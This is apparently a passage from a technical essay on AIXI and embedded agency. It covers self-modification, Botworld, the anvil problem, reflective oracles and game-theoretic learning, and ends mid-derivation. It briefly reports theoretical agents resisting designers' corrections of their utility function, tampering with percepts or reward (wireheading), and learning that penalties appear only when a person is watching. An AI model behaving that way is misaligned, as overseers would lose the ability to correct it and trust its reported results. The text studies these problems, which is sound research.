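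Each action in their model has two parts: something the agent does in the world, such as moving a chess piece, and the name of the policy that will choose the next action. Orseau and Ring had studied a similar model in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011). An agent that always names its present policy never changes. In a variant, the agent picks its next utility function, which scores each history, and then does whatever scores best under it. For AIXI, the score is the latest reward. The model also covers accidents. If a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer, it has in effect picked a new policy.

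Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of valuing an action. Let h be the history, a the action and e the next percept. Let $u_t$ be the agent's present utility function and $u_{t+1}$ the one it is about to adopt. Let π be the policy it is evaluating, $\pi_{t+1}$ the policy it has just named as its successor, and γ the discount on later rewards. The three values are

$$\text{hedonistic: } \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t+1}(hae)+\gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\,]$$

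$$\text{ignorant: } \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_t(hae)+\gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\,]$$

$$\text{realistic: } \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_t(hae)+\gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}(hae)\,]$$

A hedonistic agent evaluates each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts what its future self would do.

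In their example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves, and a bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that ten games remain, that a win is worth 1, and that the agent wins eight games in ten. After the change, every move looks equally good to it, so it plays carelessly and wins one in ten. Without discounting, the three agents value the options as follows:

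| Agent | No change | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 1 |

The theorems match the table. For a hedonistic agent, switching to "always 1" is optimal in every environment. At worst, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep its perfect score. An ignorant agent is indifferent to rewrites, so it may ruin itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy switches only to policies that act equally well by its original standard. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

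Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its own goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self shares them. The theorems show that this argument holds only if the agent foresees what a rewrite will do and judges the result by its current goals.

AIXI fits the ignorant formula because it assumes that its later actions will come from the same maximisation, whatever it does now. Everitt and colleagues say that agents are typically ignorant if their designers assumed that actions can never affect the agent itself. The case for AIXI is therefore that a small repair would be enough. If AIXI kept its rewards and programs but calculated later actions from the policy that will actually control them, it would have no reason to become a different agent.

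The realistic agent has drawbacks of its own. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they want it to explore more than its beliefs justify, it may rewrite itself to stop the extra exploration. The theorem also doesn't cover tampering with percepts, so a realistic chess agent might still hack the chess program to report wins. Finally, the agent knows from the start which of its actions rewrite it, and Everitt and colleagues leave open how it could learn this.

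### What the proof assumes

Suppose a realistic agent names a successor that would respond badly to some percept that might come next. If the agent instead took the same action in the world but named its original policy, the same percepts would follow with the same probabilities, and the original policy would respond better to that percept. So an optimal agent would never name the bad successor.

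This argument works only if the percepts have the same probabilities whichever policy the agent names. Everitt and colleagues assume this explicitly, calling it mainly technical and reasonable if the agent's internals are fairly secure from outside.

Newcomb's predictor violates the assumption because she reads the agent's program. A realistic agent that would otherwise take both boxes would name a one-boxing successor before the predictor reads its program, just as the CDT agent does when it hears about the game a day early. The realistic agent's formula can handle such a predictor once its beliefs include her, but the conclusion that the agent has no reason to change itself no longer holds. The theorem therefore can't refute the charge of reflective inconsistency, which is about environments that respond to the agent's policy.

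### The Precommitment game

In 2014 Nate Soares designed a game in which a robot's program affects what happens to the robot. The game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots keep their programs in memory registers that other robots can read.

The grid has two cells and the game lasts five steps. Rob, the player's robot, starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1. The other robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100, and has shields that Rob can't break in time. Rob's reward is the value of everything that robots in the left cell hold at the end, if Rob is there too.

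Omega will trade its cargo for Rob's only if Rob has visibly committed to the trade. Omega checks whether the first eight registers contain a short, fixed sequence of code: a loop that waits for a turn, an instruction to drop the cargo, and another wait. Rob may run any code after that, so Omega doesn't need to simulate the whole program, which may be enormous. Omega may reject some partners that would have honored the trade, but it can't be tricked by one that wouldn't.

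To win, Rob has to:

1. Move to the right cell.
2. Wait, with the required code in its registers, while Omega inspects them.
3. Drop the $1 cargo as Omega drops the $100 cargo.
4. Pick up the $100 cargo.
5. Return to the left cell.

A few lines of fixed code can do all this and earn $100. Soares wanted to know whether a general learner could work it out by playing many times and keeping its memory between games. Rob can read Omega's program, so none of the rules are hidden.

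If AIXItl is installed in Rob and its chosen action goes to the register that drives the motors, it can move, lift things and drop them. But the registers that Omega inspects hold AIXItl's code, and none of its actions can alter them. Omega therefore never agrees to trade, and AIXItl gets at most $1 however long it plays. AIXI, which is uncomputable, would do no better in a world that could contain it.

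Soares concedes that an AIXItl outside Botworld, asked to write Rob's program, could write the winning one. This resembles the test for reflective inconsistency, because AIXItl would pick a different program to play in its place. But AIXItl loses because it can write only to the motor register, and any program with that limit would lose too, even one that followed a decision rule Soares liked better. AIXItl also makes no mistake about the world, since $1 is the most its available actions can earn. One critic blamed the part that connects AIXItl to the robot and said that bad connections can defeat a program of any intelligence.

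A fair comparison would give AIXItl the same access to the registers as the winning program. The obvious way is to connect AIXItl's output to the registers, so that each action is a new program for Rob. Soares objects that the agent would no longer be AIXItl after its first action, so Hutter's theorems would stop applying. Nobody knows whether the program that replaces it would have a model of the environment. Several commenters added that AIXItl would probably overwrite itself with useless code long before it had learned anything.

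### AIXItl on a virtual machine

One commenter proposed getting around this by running AIXItl inside a larger program that protects it. In each cycle, the larger program shows AIXItl the robot's whole memory and treats AIXItl's action as a new program for the robot. It saves a backup of AIXItl, then installs and runs the new program. When the new program ends, an added instruction reloads the backup, and the next cycle begins. The new program has no direct access to the backup and is written in a language in which every program eventually stops.

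For AIXItl, this is an ordinary environment in which an action is a complete program and a percept is the state of the robot after the program has run. AIXItl doesn't have to understand that it is inside the robot, or that a long time may pass between its action and the next percept. The equation stays the same, so the commenter regards this as AIXItl rather than a variant.

This reply seems right for the Precommitment game. Omega looks at only eight registers, so the others can hold the backup, and AIXItl can experiment with programs for Rob until it finds one that satisfies Omega.

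Soares answered such proposals by narrowing the claim. He said that some variant of AIXItl could probably be made to perform well, but that adapting AIXItl was a backward way to study self-modification when other models existed for that purpose. He argued that Hutter had designed AIXItl to be at least as good as any rival within its limits, and that a physical AIXItl lacks this property however one connects it. This is a fair criticism of the loose version of Hutter's theorem, but the exact version does not guarantee that AIXItl will win such games.

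The protective program's author admits that AIXItl doesn't control the backup or understand that it might die, and that a stricter Omega could forbid the backup. Soares had earlier sketched such a game, in which the other robot brings its treasure to Rob's home cell only if Rob's code is exactly the smallest program that never acts. A backup would break this rule, so Rob has to erase itself permanently. A fixed program can do that, but AIXItl would have to get it right the first time, because after erasing itself it couldn't use what it had learned.

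### A game against a hot computer

Soares's other example doesn't require anyone to read code. Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if Omega defects. If Rob exploits a cooperating Omega, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets nothing. To exploit, Rob must first do a lot of computation, which heats up its hardware, and Omega defects whenever Rob heats up.

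A robot that stays cool and cooperates gets 2. AIXItl runs about $2^l$ candidate policies before every action, including cooperating, so it is always hot. It therefore gets 1 even if it decided to cooperate from the start.

One commenter suggested that Rob could run hot in every round and cooperate in most of them, which would make temperature useless as a signal. That might work against an Omega that adapts, but this Omega has committed to its rule. The virtual machine helps more, because if AIXItl writes a program for the whole game and stays inactive while that program runs, the robot stays cool during play.

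Without that arrangement, this case is closer to real reflective inconsistency than the Precommitment game. AIXItl can take every action the cool robot can, but it earns less because of how it decides. If it could choose a substitute, it would choose the cool robot. But Omega penalises a method of deciding, which Yudkowsky and Soares would later call unfair in their discussion of Newcomb's problem. The best defence of the game is that computation produces heat, so a penalty on it doesn't require a hostile designer. The game is evidence against AIXItl as a design for a physical machine, but weaker evidence against AIXI's way of comparing actions, because a causal or evidential agent that ran the same enormous search would also lose.

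### The anvil

In the games above, AIXItl knows what it can earn, whereas the best-known story about a physical AIXI is about a mistake. Researchers give AIXI a robot body and reward it for scientific discoveries, and it drops an anvil on its own head to see what will happen.

*The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue that Rob Bensinger posted on LessWrong, explains why AIXI might fail to predict what happens when its computer is destroyed. AIXI can learn all about the computer in its body, even using a sensor to scan each transistor. But nothing it learns about the computer changes the equation's assumption that AIXI will choose the next action with its memory intact. So AIXI might expect to keep seeing the laboratory after an impact that destroys the computer. If it has noticed that dirt on the camera spoils the picture, it might even expect a clearer view with the camera gone.

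The natural remedy is to train AIXI to be careful by lowering its reward whenever it starts to lift the anvil, but Bensinger's critic of AIXI has several objections. AIXI would learn what its trainers consider dangerous, so it would have no reason to avoid an unfamiliar danger they overlooked. It would learn to expect small, brief penalties, and might accept one for the chance of a large reward at the bottom of a cliff. It would also notice that the penalties come only when a person is near the button. Training would help even less against memory damage, which might erase the lesson.

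The critic also rejects adding programs that stop. A program that reproduces everything AIXI has seen and then stops when the anvil lands is longer than one that reproduces the same history and continues. If the stopping condition takes 20 extra bits, the program that stops has about a millionth of the other's weight, and AIXI has no experience of dying that could offset the difference.

That argument shows that AIXI would think death unlikely, but a small probability can be enough to deter it. Suppose that AIXI earns an average reward of r per cycle and has N cycles left. Let d be the weight of programs in which the anvil ends all reward, and g the immediate reward for the experiment. If all the other programs predict that life will go on as before, AIXI refuses when

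$$d\,r\,N>g$$

With r = 0.9, g = 1 and d = one in a million, it refuses if more than about 1.1 million cycles remain. At ten cycles a second, that is about 31 hours.

Some programs predict that life gets better after the anvil. Let v be the weight of those in which AIXI then receives the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle. They add v(1 − r)N to the value of the experiment, so the condition becomes

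$$N\,[\,d\,r-v(1-r)\,]>g$$

An AIXI that earns 0.9 per cycle has little to gain from an afterlife, so v would have to be more than nine times d to cancel the danger. An AIXI that earns 0.1 has little to lose, so v would only have to be more than one ninth of d. The problem is therefore more limited than the story suggests, but it remains, and it is worst for an inexperienced AIXI with low rewards and little time left.

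### What AIXI can learn about its body

An anonymous AIXI researcher, replying to Bensinger, argued that receiving no more percepts is not importantly different from receiving "black" forever with the lowest reward. AIXI considers every computable possibility of that sort. It might drop an anvil before learning that this is dangerous, but so might any other learner. The researcher added that AIXI never explores more than its beliefs justify, so teaching it caution might be easier than raising a teenager.

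Other commenters pointed out that people are not born careful either. Parents keep small children alive, and the children learn from pain to avoid injury. People who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly. A designer could add pain to AIXI with a sensor that lowers its reward whenever something strains the robot's body. AIXI would learn to avoid the signal long before it understood what the signal meant.

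A commenter on Bensinger's dialogue proposed running AIXI on several machines that share data but are in different places. When one machine breaks, AIXI can no longer see or act there. It could learn that losing a machine reduces its reward, and infer that losing all of them would be very bad. Another commenter, who had discussed the anvil problem with Hutter, reported that Hutter didn't expect it to matter in practice. AIXI would watch its own arms through its camera and form a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions.

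The disagreement centred on that exception. One defender of AIXI argued at length that its programs could learn any fact about the robot that a person could, then tried to describe such a program in detail. The program would simulate the physics of the whole robot and use AIXI's action to set the voltage on the wire from the processor to the motors. If a laser cut the simulated processor in half, the voltage would still follow AIXI's action, because the program doesn't get the voltage from the processor. The defender concluded that the critics had been right about the boundary.

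AIXI can easily represent damage to the robot's arms and motors, because they lie beyond the point where the action enters the program. To represent damage to the processor, a program needs an extra rule, such as "once the processor breaks, ignore the action". Programs with this rule are computable, so AIXI's hypothesis class contains them. The rule can instead hand control of the robot to a successor, such as a simpler program that takes over after a rewrite. But AIXI needs to give these programs enough weight before the damage happens, when its experience may contain nothing that favours them.

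None of this makes AIXI reflectively inconsistent. If AIXI predicts that anvils are harmless, it expects no gain from being replaced by a program that avoids them. If it has learned that they are dangerous, it already avoids them. In the first case its predictions are badly wrong, and more evidence could correct them, but they give it no reason to switch to a different rule.

### Death as missing probability

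AIXI's original equation already contains something like death. Some of its programs print percepts for a while and then run forever without printing another. If AIXI's programs together give the next percept e a probability ν, those probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is

$$L(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, 2016) interprets this missing probability as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die after taking action a. Dying is then equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever.

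This makes AIXI's attitude to death depend on where zero falls on the reward scale, which ought not to matter. Suppose AIXI can live for ten more cycles at a reward of 0.5 each, or die now. Living is worth 5 and dying is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth −5 but leaves dying at 0, so AIXI would rather die. If it couldn't die, the subtraction would lower the value of every policy by the same amount and change none of its choices. Martin, Everitt and Hutter conclude that shifting the rewards can turn a suicidal agent into one that always protects itself.

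Hutter's original equation is even stricter, because it excludes any program that stops producing output early, along with the rewards the program would have given before it stopped.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter also prove that AIXI becomes more confident of surviving the longer it lives. Each new percept eliminates the programs that would have stopped producing percepts by then, and no percept can confirm that AIXI has died. This is reasonable up to a point, since someone who has crossed a bridge a thousand times has some reason to trust it. But cycles without an anvil can't eliminate a program that stops producing percepts only when an anvil lands, so a long life without anvils is not evidence for or against that program.

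AIXI can assign a probability to the end of its percepts and can act to avoid it, so the anvil story's claim that AIXI can't conceive of dying isn't quite true. Its probabilities may be poor, and its designers may have chosen a reward scale on which death scores higher than survival. Either would be a serious fault in a real machine, but AIXI would still be acting correctly by its own standard.

### Learning from overridden actions

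Cole Wyeth, who later wrote with Hutter about embeddedness failures, proposed a way for AIXI to learn about its processor without destroying it. Hutter had insisted to Wyeth that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head, arguing that people who believed in immaterial souls had mostly stayed alive. They eventually found that they disagreed because they had made different assumptions about what AIXI does after something interferes with its choices.

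Suppose AIXI decides to raise its left arm, but electrodes in its processor make it raise the right one. On the usual reading of the equation, the history records "right arm" as the action, and the camera shows the right arm going up. These match, so AIXI learns nothing about the electrodes. Wyeth compares this AIXI to someone who watches a careless friend play a video game and then takes over the controller. The new player learns nothing about the game's rules from the friend's mistakes.

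In Wyeth's version, AIXI ignores the recorded actions. It works out from its percepts what it would have chosen in each earlier cycle, starting from the first:

$$a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

π is AIXI's ordinary policy, and $a^*_t$ is the action it would have taken at time t. AIXI then applies its equation to these calculated actions and the real percepts. The history contains "left arm" followed by a picture of the right arm going up. A program can predict this mismatch if it includes a rule that the electrodes redirect the arm. Otherwise, it has to store the mismatch as extra data.

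If the robot has four possible movements, each surprise takes 2 bits to store. A rule for electrodes that makes a program 20 bits longer therefore makes up for the added length after ten tests, and after twenty the program is ahead by a factor of about a million. Wyeth expects AIXI to go on to more general rules about how physical interference with its processor changes its movements. AIXI should then think that an anvil would probably interfere permanently, and that its reward might stop for good.

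Wyeth also proves a more exact result. Let μ be an environment and let f be the interference, meaning a rule that turns each intended action into an actual one. Let $\mu_f$ be a single environment that receives the intended action, applies f to it and then responds as μ would. The modified AIXI, with f interfering, gets the same expected reward in μ as an ordinary AIXI gets in $\mu_f$:

$$V_{\mu}^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}=V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi}$$

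Here $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the modified policy. If the interference is computable, AIXI's hypothesis class already contains $\mu_f$, so AIXI can treat interference with its choices as part of its environment. Agent and environment are still separate, but AIXI can learn what happens when something violates that separation.

The step from the theorem to anvils is informal. It requires engineers to let AIXI see its own movements, for example in a mirror, and to interfere gently with its processor while its body is still too weak to do much harm. The argument also assumes an almost perfect AIXI, because a rough approximation would sometimes choose differently when it recalculated an old decision, and might mistake its own errors for interference.

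Improvements are harder for AIXI to learn about than damage. The ideal AIXI has no use for a faster processor, but an approximation does. Wyeth suggests that an approximation might regard its past mistakes as interference and seek more computing power to reduce it, but he hasn't been able to prove this. One commenter doubted that any agent could predict in detail what a much more capable version of itself would do. The proposal also doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, since μ still depends only on actions, not on the policy behind them.

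Wyeth's version depends entirely on AIXI's memory of its percepts, which the environment can change on a real machine. Orseau and Ring built a framework for agents whose memory belongs to the environment. They found that it is hard to guarantee that memories are trustworthy, even with infinite computing power. They also found environments in which only an agent that behaves randomly can do as well as possible. For example, a robot might have to turn left at one junction and right at the next, when the two look identical and something erases its memory in between. If it always makes the same choice from the same information, it turns the same way twice and fails, but if it tosses a coin at each junction, it succeeds a quarter of the time. Choosing randomly has no advantage under AIXI's equation, because the equation assumes that the history in AIXI's memory really happened.

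## Can AIXI's hypotheses include an agent like itself?

AIXI's hypothesis class contains no copy of AIXI, because choosing the best action against all the environments in the class is harder than computing any one of them. Since 2015, researchers have solved this problem by giving the agent and its environments access to the same "reflective oracle". The resulting agent can model its copies exactly, but if it judges actions by what they cause, it can still defect against them.

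### AIXI's level of computability

Computability theory sorts problems into levels according to how well an ordinary program can approximate the answers. Leike and Hutter placed AIXI and its environments on this scale:

| Level | What a program can do | What belongs there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computable ($\Delta^0_1$) | Give the answer to any chosen precision and stop | Chess, or any simulation that always finishes |
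| Lower semicomputable ($\Sigma^0_1$) | Produce estimates that only rise towards the answer, with no sign of how much is missing | AIXI's environments, and the weighted mixture of them all |
| Limit computable ($\Delta^0_2$) | Produce estimates that rise and fall but eventually settle, with no sign of when | A near-optimal AIXI, with the recursive formula for value |
| One level higher ($\Delta^0_3$) | Produce estimates that settle, but only with the help of a device that knows which ordinary programs halt | Exact AIXI, at most |

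The mixture of environments stays on the second level because computing it only requires adding up weights as programs print their output. The value of an action is a ratio of two such sums, so estimates of it can fall as well as rise. Picking the best action requires comparing these values, and possible ties add another level of difficulty. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that exact AIXI is no higher than $\Delta^0_3$ and that on some universal machines it is at least as hard as the halting problem (determining whether a program will ever stop).

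Leike and Hutter also prove that AIXI is incomputable on every universal machine. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. An environment could then run this program, give reward 0 as long as the agent does what the program does, and give reward 1 in every cycle after the first deviation. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight w. As AIXI follows its own policy and keeps receiving 0, the reward it expects from continuing eventually falls below w. But the expected reward for deviating is still at least w, because every percept so far has matched this environment. AIXI would therefore deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

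A lower semicomputable environment can't contain AIXI either. Such an environment would have to approximate the probability of each of AIXI's actions from below. Since AIXI always takes exactly one action, one could then compute its choice by waiting until the estimate for some action passed one half, but AIXI's choice is incomputable. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe AIXI as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment.

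AIXItl's candidate policies don't have enough time to run a second AIXItl. Raising the time limit t doesn't help, because AIXItl's own running time rises in proportion. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring argue that neither AIXI nor AIXItl can predict, even in principle, that people will give it more efficient code. This is a little too strong, since some of AIXI's programs model worlds where a simpler successor gets control of AIXI's robot, though none of them can contain AIXI's own calculation.

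### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists met a similar difficulty before AIXI existed. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and otherwise the second wins. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing power, and each knows the other's code.

If each player tries to predict the other's choice by running the other's program, the two programs keep starting each other and neither player ever makes a choice. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which cup Westley has poisoned by considering what Westley thinks Vizzini will think.

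A better method of prediction would not help. If the first player is going to choose heads and the second can work this out, the second chooses tails. If the first can work that out too, it also chooses tails, which contradicts the assumption that it was going to choose heads. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) add in *Reflective Oracles* that a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells which programs halt, would not solve the problem. A player with one can predict ordinary programs, but in general it can't predict another player that has one.

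Learning agents need a weaker condition. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever, start with beliefs about each other's strategies, and always act optimally on those beliefs. If each player's beliefs give some weight to the others' actual strategies, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Kalai and Lehrer called this weight a "grain of truth". The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategy for a player that does not know which strategy in the class it faces.

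Some small classes of strategies contain a best reply to an unknown member of the class. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one such class consists of all the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A player who faces an unknown member of this class should cooperate until it expects the other to defect soon, and then defect forever. That strategy is also in the class. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that adding tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats the other player's last move, breaks this property, because the best reply is then more complicated than any strategy in the class. The class of all strategies contains every best reply, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each strategy some weight.

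### How a reflective oracle works

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the outputs of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. A query consists of a machine M, which may flip coins and call the oracle, and a number p. It asks whether the probability that M returns 1 is greater than p. If M always halts and returns 0 or 1, the oracle O must obey two rules:

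$$P(M^O=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=1$$

$$P(M^O=1)<p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=0$$

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer 0 or 1, or choose between them at random. Each call is independent, even when a machine repeats the same query.

A machine can try to contradict the oracle by asking whether the machine itself will return 1 with a probability above 0.5, and then doing the opposite. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that the machine returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 0.5, the oracle would always answer 1, and the machine would never return 1. If 1 − q were below 0.5, the oracle would always answer 0, and the machine would always return 1. The only consistent value is q = 0.5, so both the oracle's answer and the machine's output are coin flips. With a threshold of 0.3, the same reasoning gives q = 0.7, and the machine returns 1 with probability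 0.3.

The second rule changes for machines that may never halt. The oracle must answer 0 if the probability that M returns 0 is above 1 − p. Suppose a machine returns 1 with probability 0.4, returns 0 with probability 0.4, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.4 and 0 for thresholds above 0.6, and it can give either answer in between. In effect, its answers divide the 0.2 probability of running forever between the two outputs.

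### Why such an oracle exists

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that a reflective oracle exists by imagining an infinite table. The table gives each machine's probability of returning 1 and each query's probability of getting the answer 1. From any table, one can write a new one:

- If a machine's next step is an ordinary computation, copy the entry for the state that the machine reaches.
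- If the next step is a coin flip or a call to the oracle, average the entries for the two states that could follow, using the probabilities of the two results.
- If the machine has halted, enter its output.
- For a query (M, p), enter 1 if the old table puts M's probability above p, 0 if it puts it below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal.

A reflective oracle corresponds to a fixed point of this procedure, which is a table that the procedure can return unchanged. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists if the permitted new tables don't change abruptly as the old table changes.

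The free choice in the last rule satisfies this condition. A graph can show this for the machine that contradicts the oracle. The horizontal axis is the machine's probability x of returning 1, and the vertical axis is the oracle's probability q of answering 1. The machine's behaviour is the falling line q = 1 − x. The oracle's rule is 0 to the left of x = 0.5 and 1 to the right. If the oracle could not randomise, the line would pass through the gap between these two levels. Randomising fills the gap with a vertical segment, which the line crosses halfway up.

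This proof doesn't show how to find an oracle, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein give a procedure. It lists all the queries in order. At stage k, it gives each of the first k queries an answer probability that is a multiple of $2^{-k}$, runs the machines for k steps, and checks whether the answers fit the outputs so far. If they do, it refines the answers at stage k + 1. If no refinement passes the check, it goes back and tries other answers. Each stage has finitely many options, so each answer eventually settles, although nobody can tell when. The oracle is therefore limit computable ($\Delta^0_2$). It can't serve as a halting oracle, because its random answers leave out too much information.

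### Building a reflective AIXI

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let $U_0$ and $U_1$ be their expected values on a scale from 0 to 1, and let E be a machine that returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{U_1-U_0+1}{2}$$

This probability is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent submits the query (E, 1/2) and takes the action whose number the oracle returns. For example, if action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, their values could be 1 and 0.75. E then returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes action 0. With more actions, the agent compares each one with the best so far.

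When two such agents play each other, each agent's comparison machine contains the other agent. This doesn't cause an infinite loop, because each agent queries the oracle instead of running its opponent's program. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents play a Nash equilibrium and that every Nash equilibrium of the game corresponds to some reflective oracle. In Matching Pennies, both players choose heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

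These agents start out with a model of the game. To build one that learns, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, first make a reflective version of Solomonoff's predictor. It generates a prediction in three steps:

1. Pick a machine at random, giving shorter machines more weight.
2. Calculate the probability that this machine would have produced the symbols so far. Keep the machine with that probability, and otherwise return to step 1.
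3. Output the next symbol from the machine that was kept.

Some machines run forever, so the predictor replaces each machine with one that uses the oracle to find the original's output probability. Suppose that probability is 0.7. The oracle's answers place it above 0.5, below 0.75, above 0.625, above 0.6875, and so on. Writing 1 for "above" and 0 for "below" gives the binary digits of 0.7 (0.1011…). The replacement returns the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, so it halts with probability 1 and returns 1 with probability 0.7.

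The predictor is now an oracle machine, like its hypotheses, so an environment can contain it. Its predictions converge to the true probabilities in any environment that a machine with the oracle can compute. This includes an environment that always produces the symbol to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, where the prediction converges to 50%.

Reflective AIXI adds actions as inputs to the hypotheses and uses the oracle to choose its actions. Some of its hypotheses contain other reflective AIXIs, and if it learns that it is in such a world, it plays an approximate Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues concede that the real world contains no reflective oracles. Real predictors that reason about each other will instead have to be uncertain about mathematical facts.

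Leike and colleagues supplied the missing proofs a year later. Their class contains every environment that a machine with the oracle can compute, including all the computable ones. The mixture of these environments is also in the class, and a machine with the oracle can compute an optimal policy for any member. Environments in the class can therefore contain an agent that acts optimally under uncertainty over the whole class, which solves the grain of truth problem.

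Reflective AIXI is also easier to compute than AIXI. It doesn't need to detect ties between actions, because it can act on the oracle's random answer. With the limit-computable oracle, a program that keeps improving its answer can approximate the agent's behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, but they consider its main limitation serious. The agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

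### Do such agents learn to play well?

Having a grain of truth doesn't ensure good play when the agents also have to learn the rules. Leike and colleagues show this with two agents that play Matching Pennies without knowing which game they are playing. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins the rest, although either could win more by changing its strategy. Each has a dogmatic prior that keeps it to its routine, so neither finds out that the prior is wrong.

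Thompson sampling avoids this because an agent that acts on randomly drawn hypotheses keeps exploring. Leike and colleagues prove that if every agent in a computable game uses it over the reflective class, then for any ε above 0, the probability that each agent is within ε of its best reply approaches 1. The agents don't need to know the game, and their policies are limit computable.

The guarantee applies only from the agent's present situation onwards. If exploring has led an agent into a trap, it satisfies the guarantee by doing as well as the trap allows. The agents may also respond badly in situations that never come up, because they have had no chance to learn about them.

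The 2016 paper also stated that reflective agents meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions when they know the game. Wyeth and colleagues found that it did not prove this or construct the class of strategies the proof requires, and that it wrongly required every player to know that the others were Bayesian. Their 2025 paper, which shares two authors with the earlier one, fills this gap. It constructs a strategy in that class that serves as a player's beliefs about an unknown opponent. A mixture of strategies weighted by simplicity is not quite a strategy, because the weights may add up to less than 1. The program they construct has access to its own description and uses the oracle to supply the missing probability.

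With these beliefs, Bayesian players who repeat a known game and see each other's moves end up playing almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, without artificial exploration. This holds even in games such as Matching Pennies, where the only equilibrium requires players to randomise, although a Bayesian player never has to randomise to act optimally. Wyeth and colleagues also extend the oracles to more than two symbols and apply them to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions.

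All of these results assume that the players share one oracle. Suppose two drivers must each choose a side of the road. They are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right. Each reflective oracle selects one equilibrium for everyone who consults it, but drivers with different oracles might choose different sides and crash. Wyeth and colleagues say that equilibria arise naturally only to the extent that a common oracle is natural.

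### Letting the universe compute the agent

Orseau and Ring instead have the environment do all the agent's computing, so the agent needs no special device. They begin with an agent whose code and memory the environment can change, but whose code still runs on a separate machine of unlimited power. They then remove that machine, so the agent becomes a set of bits in the universe, and the universe determines how much computing those bits can do.

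Let $\pi_t$ be the agent's bits at time t, ρ an estimate of how the universe will change them, u the utility of what has happened so far, and $\gamma_t$ the weight on time t. The value of a history is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,[\,\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\,]$$

Unlike AIXI's equation, this one has no maximum over future actions. The only choice comes at the start, when the programmers pick the highest-value program $\pi_1$ of at most $l$ bits.

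Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. The agent begins as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and utility is 1 as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy it. The best initial program is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it may have to learn a great deal about its surroundings to protect the heart. After the first step, the boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid may disappear.

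This approach can handle a predictor who reads the agent's program, provided that ρ describes her correctly. If she reads it after the programmers install it, a program that takes one box in Newcomb's problem has a higher value than one that takes both. But the formula only ranks programs and doesn't show how a good one would reason.

The model also has no agent that is best in every environment. Orseau and Ring note that for every agent, some environment always gives a reward of 0 to that agent and 1 to all others. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

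### The copy still defects

Reflective AIXI can represent its copy exactly, but it still needs a rule for determining what its action changes. Suppose two causal agents with the oracle play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same rewards as before. If the copy cooperates with probability c, the expected reward for defecting is 1 + c higher than for cooperating.

Dividing the rewards by 5, the highest possible, puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. If action 1 is to defect, the comparison machine returns 1 with probability

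$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1+c}{5}+1\right)=0.6+0.1c$$

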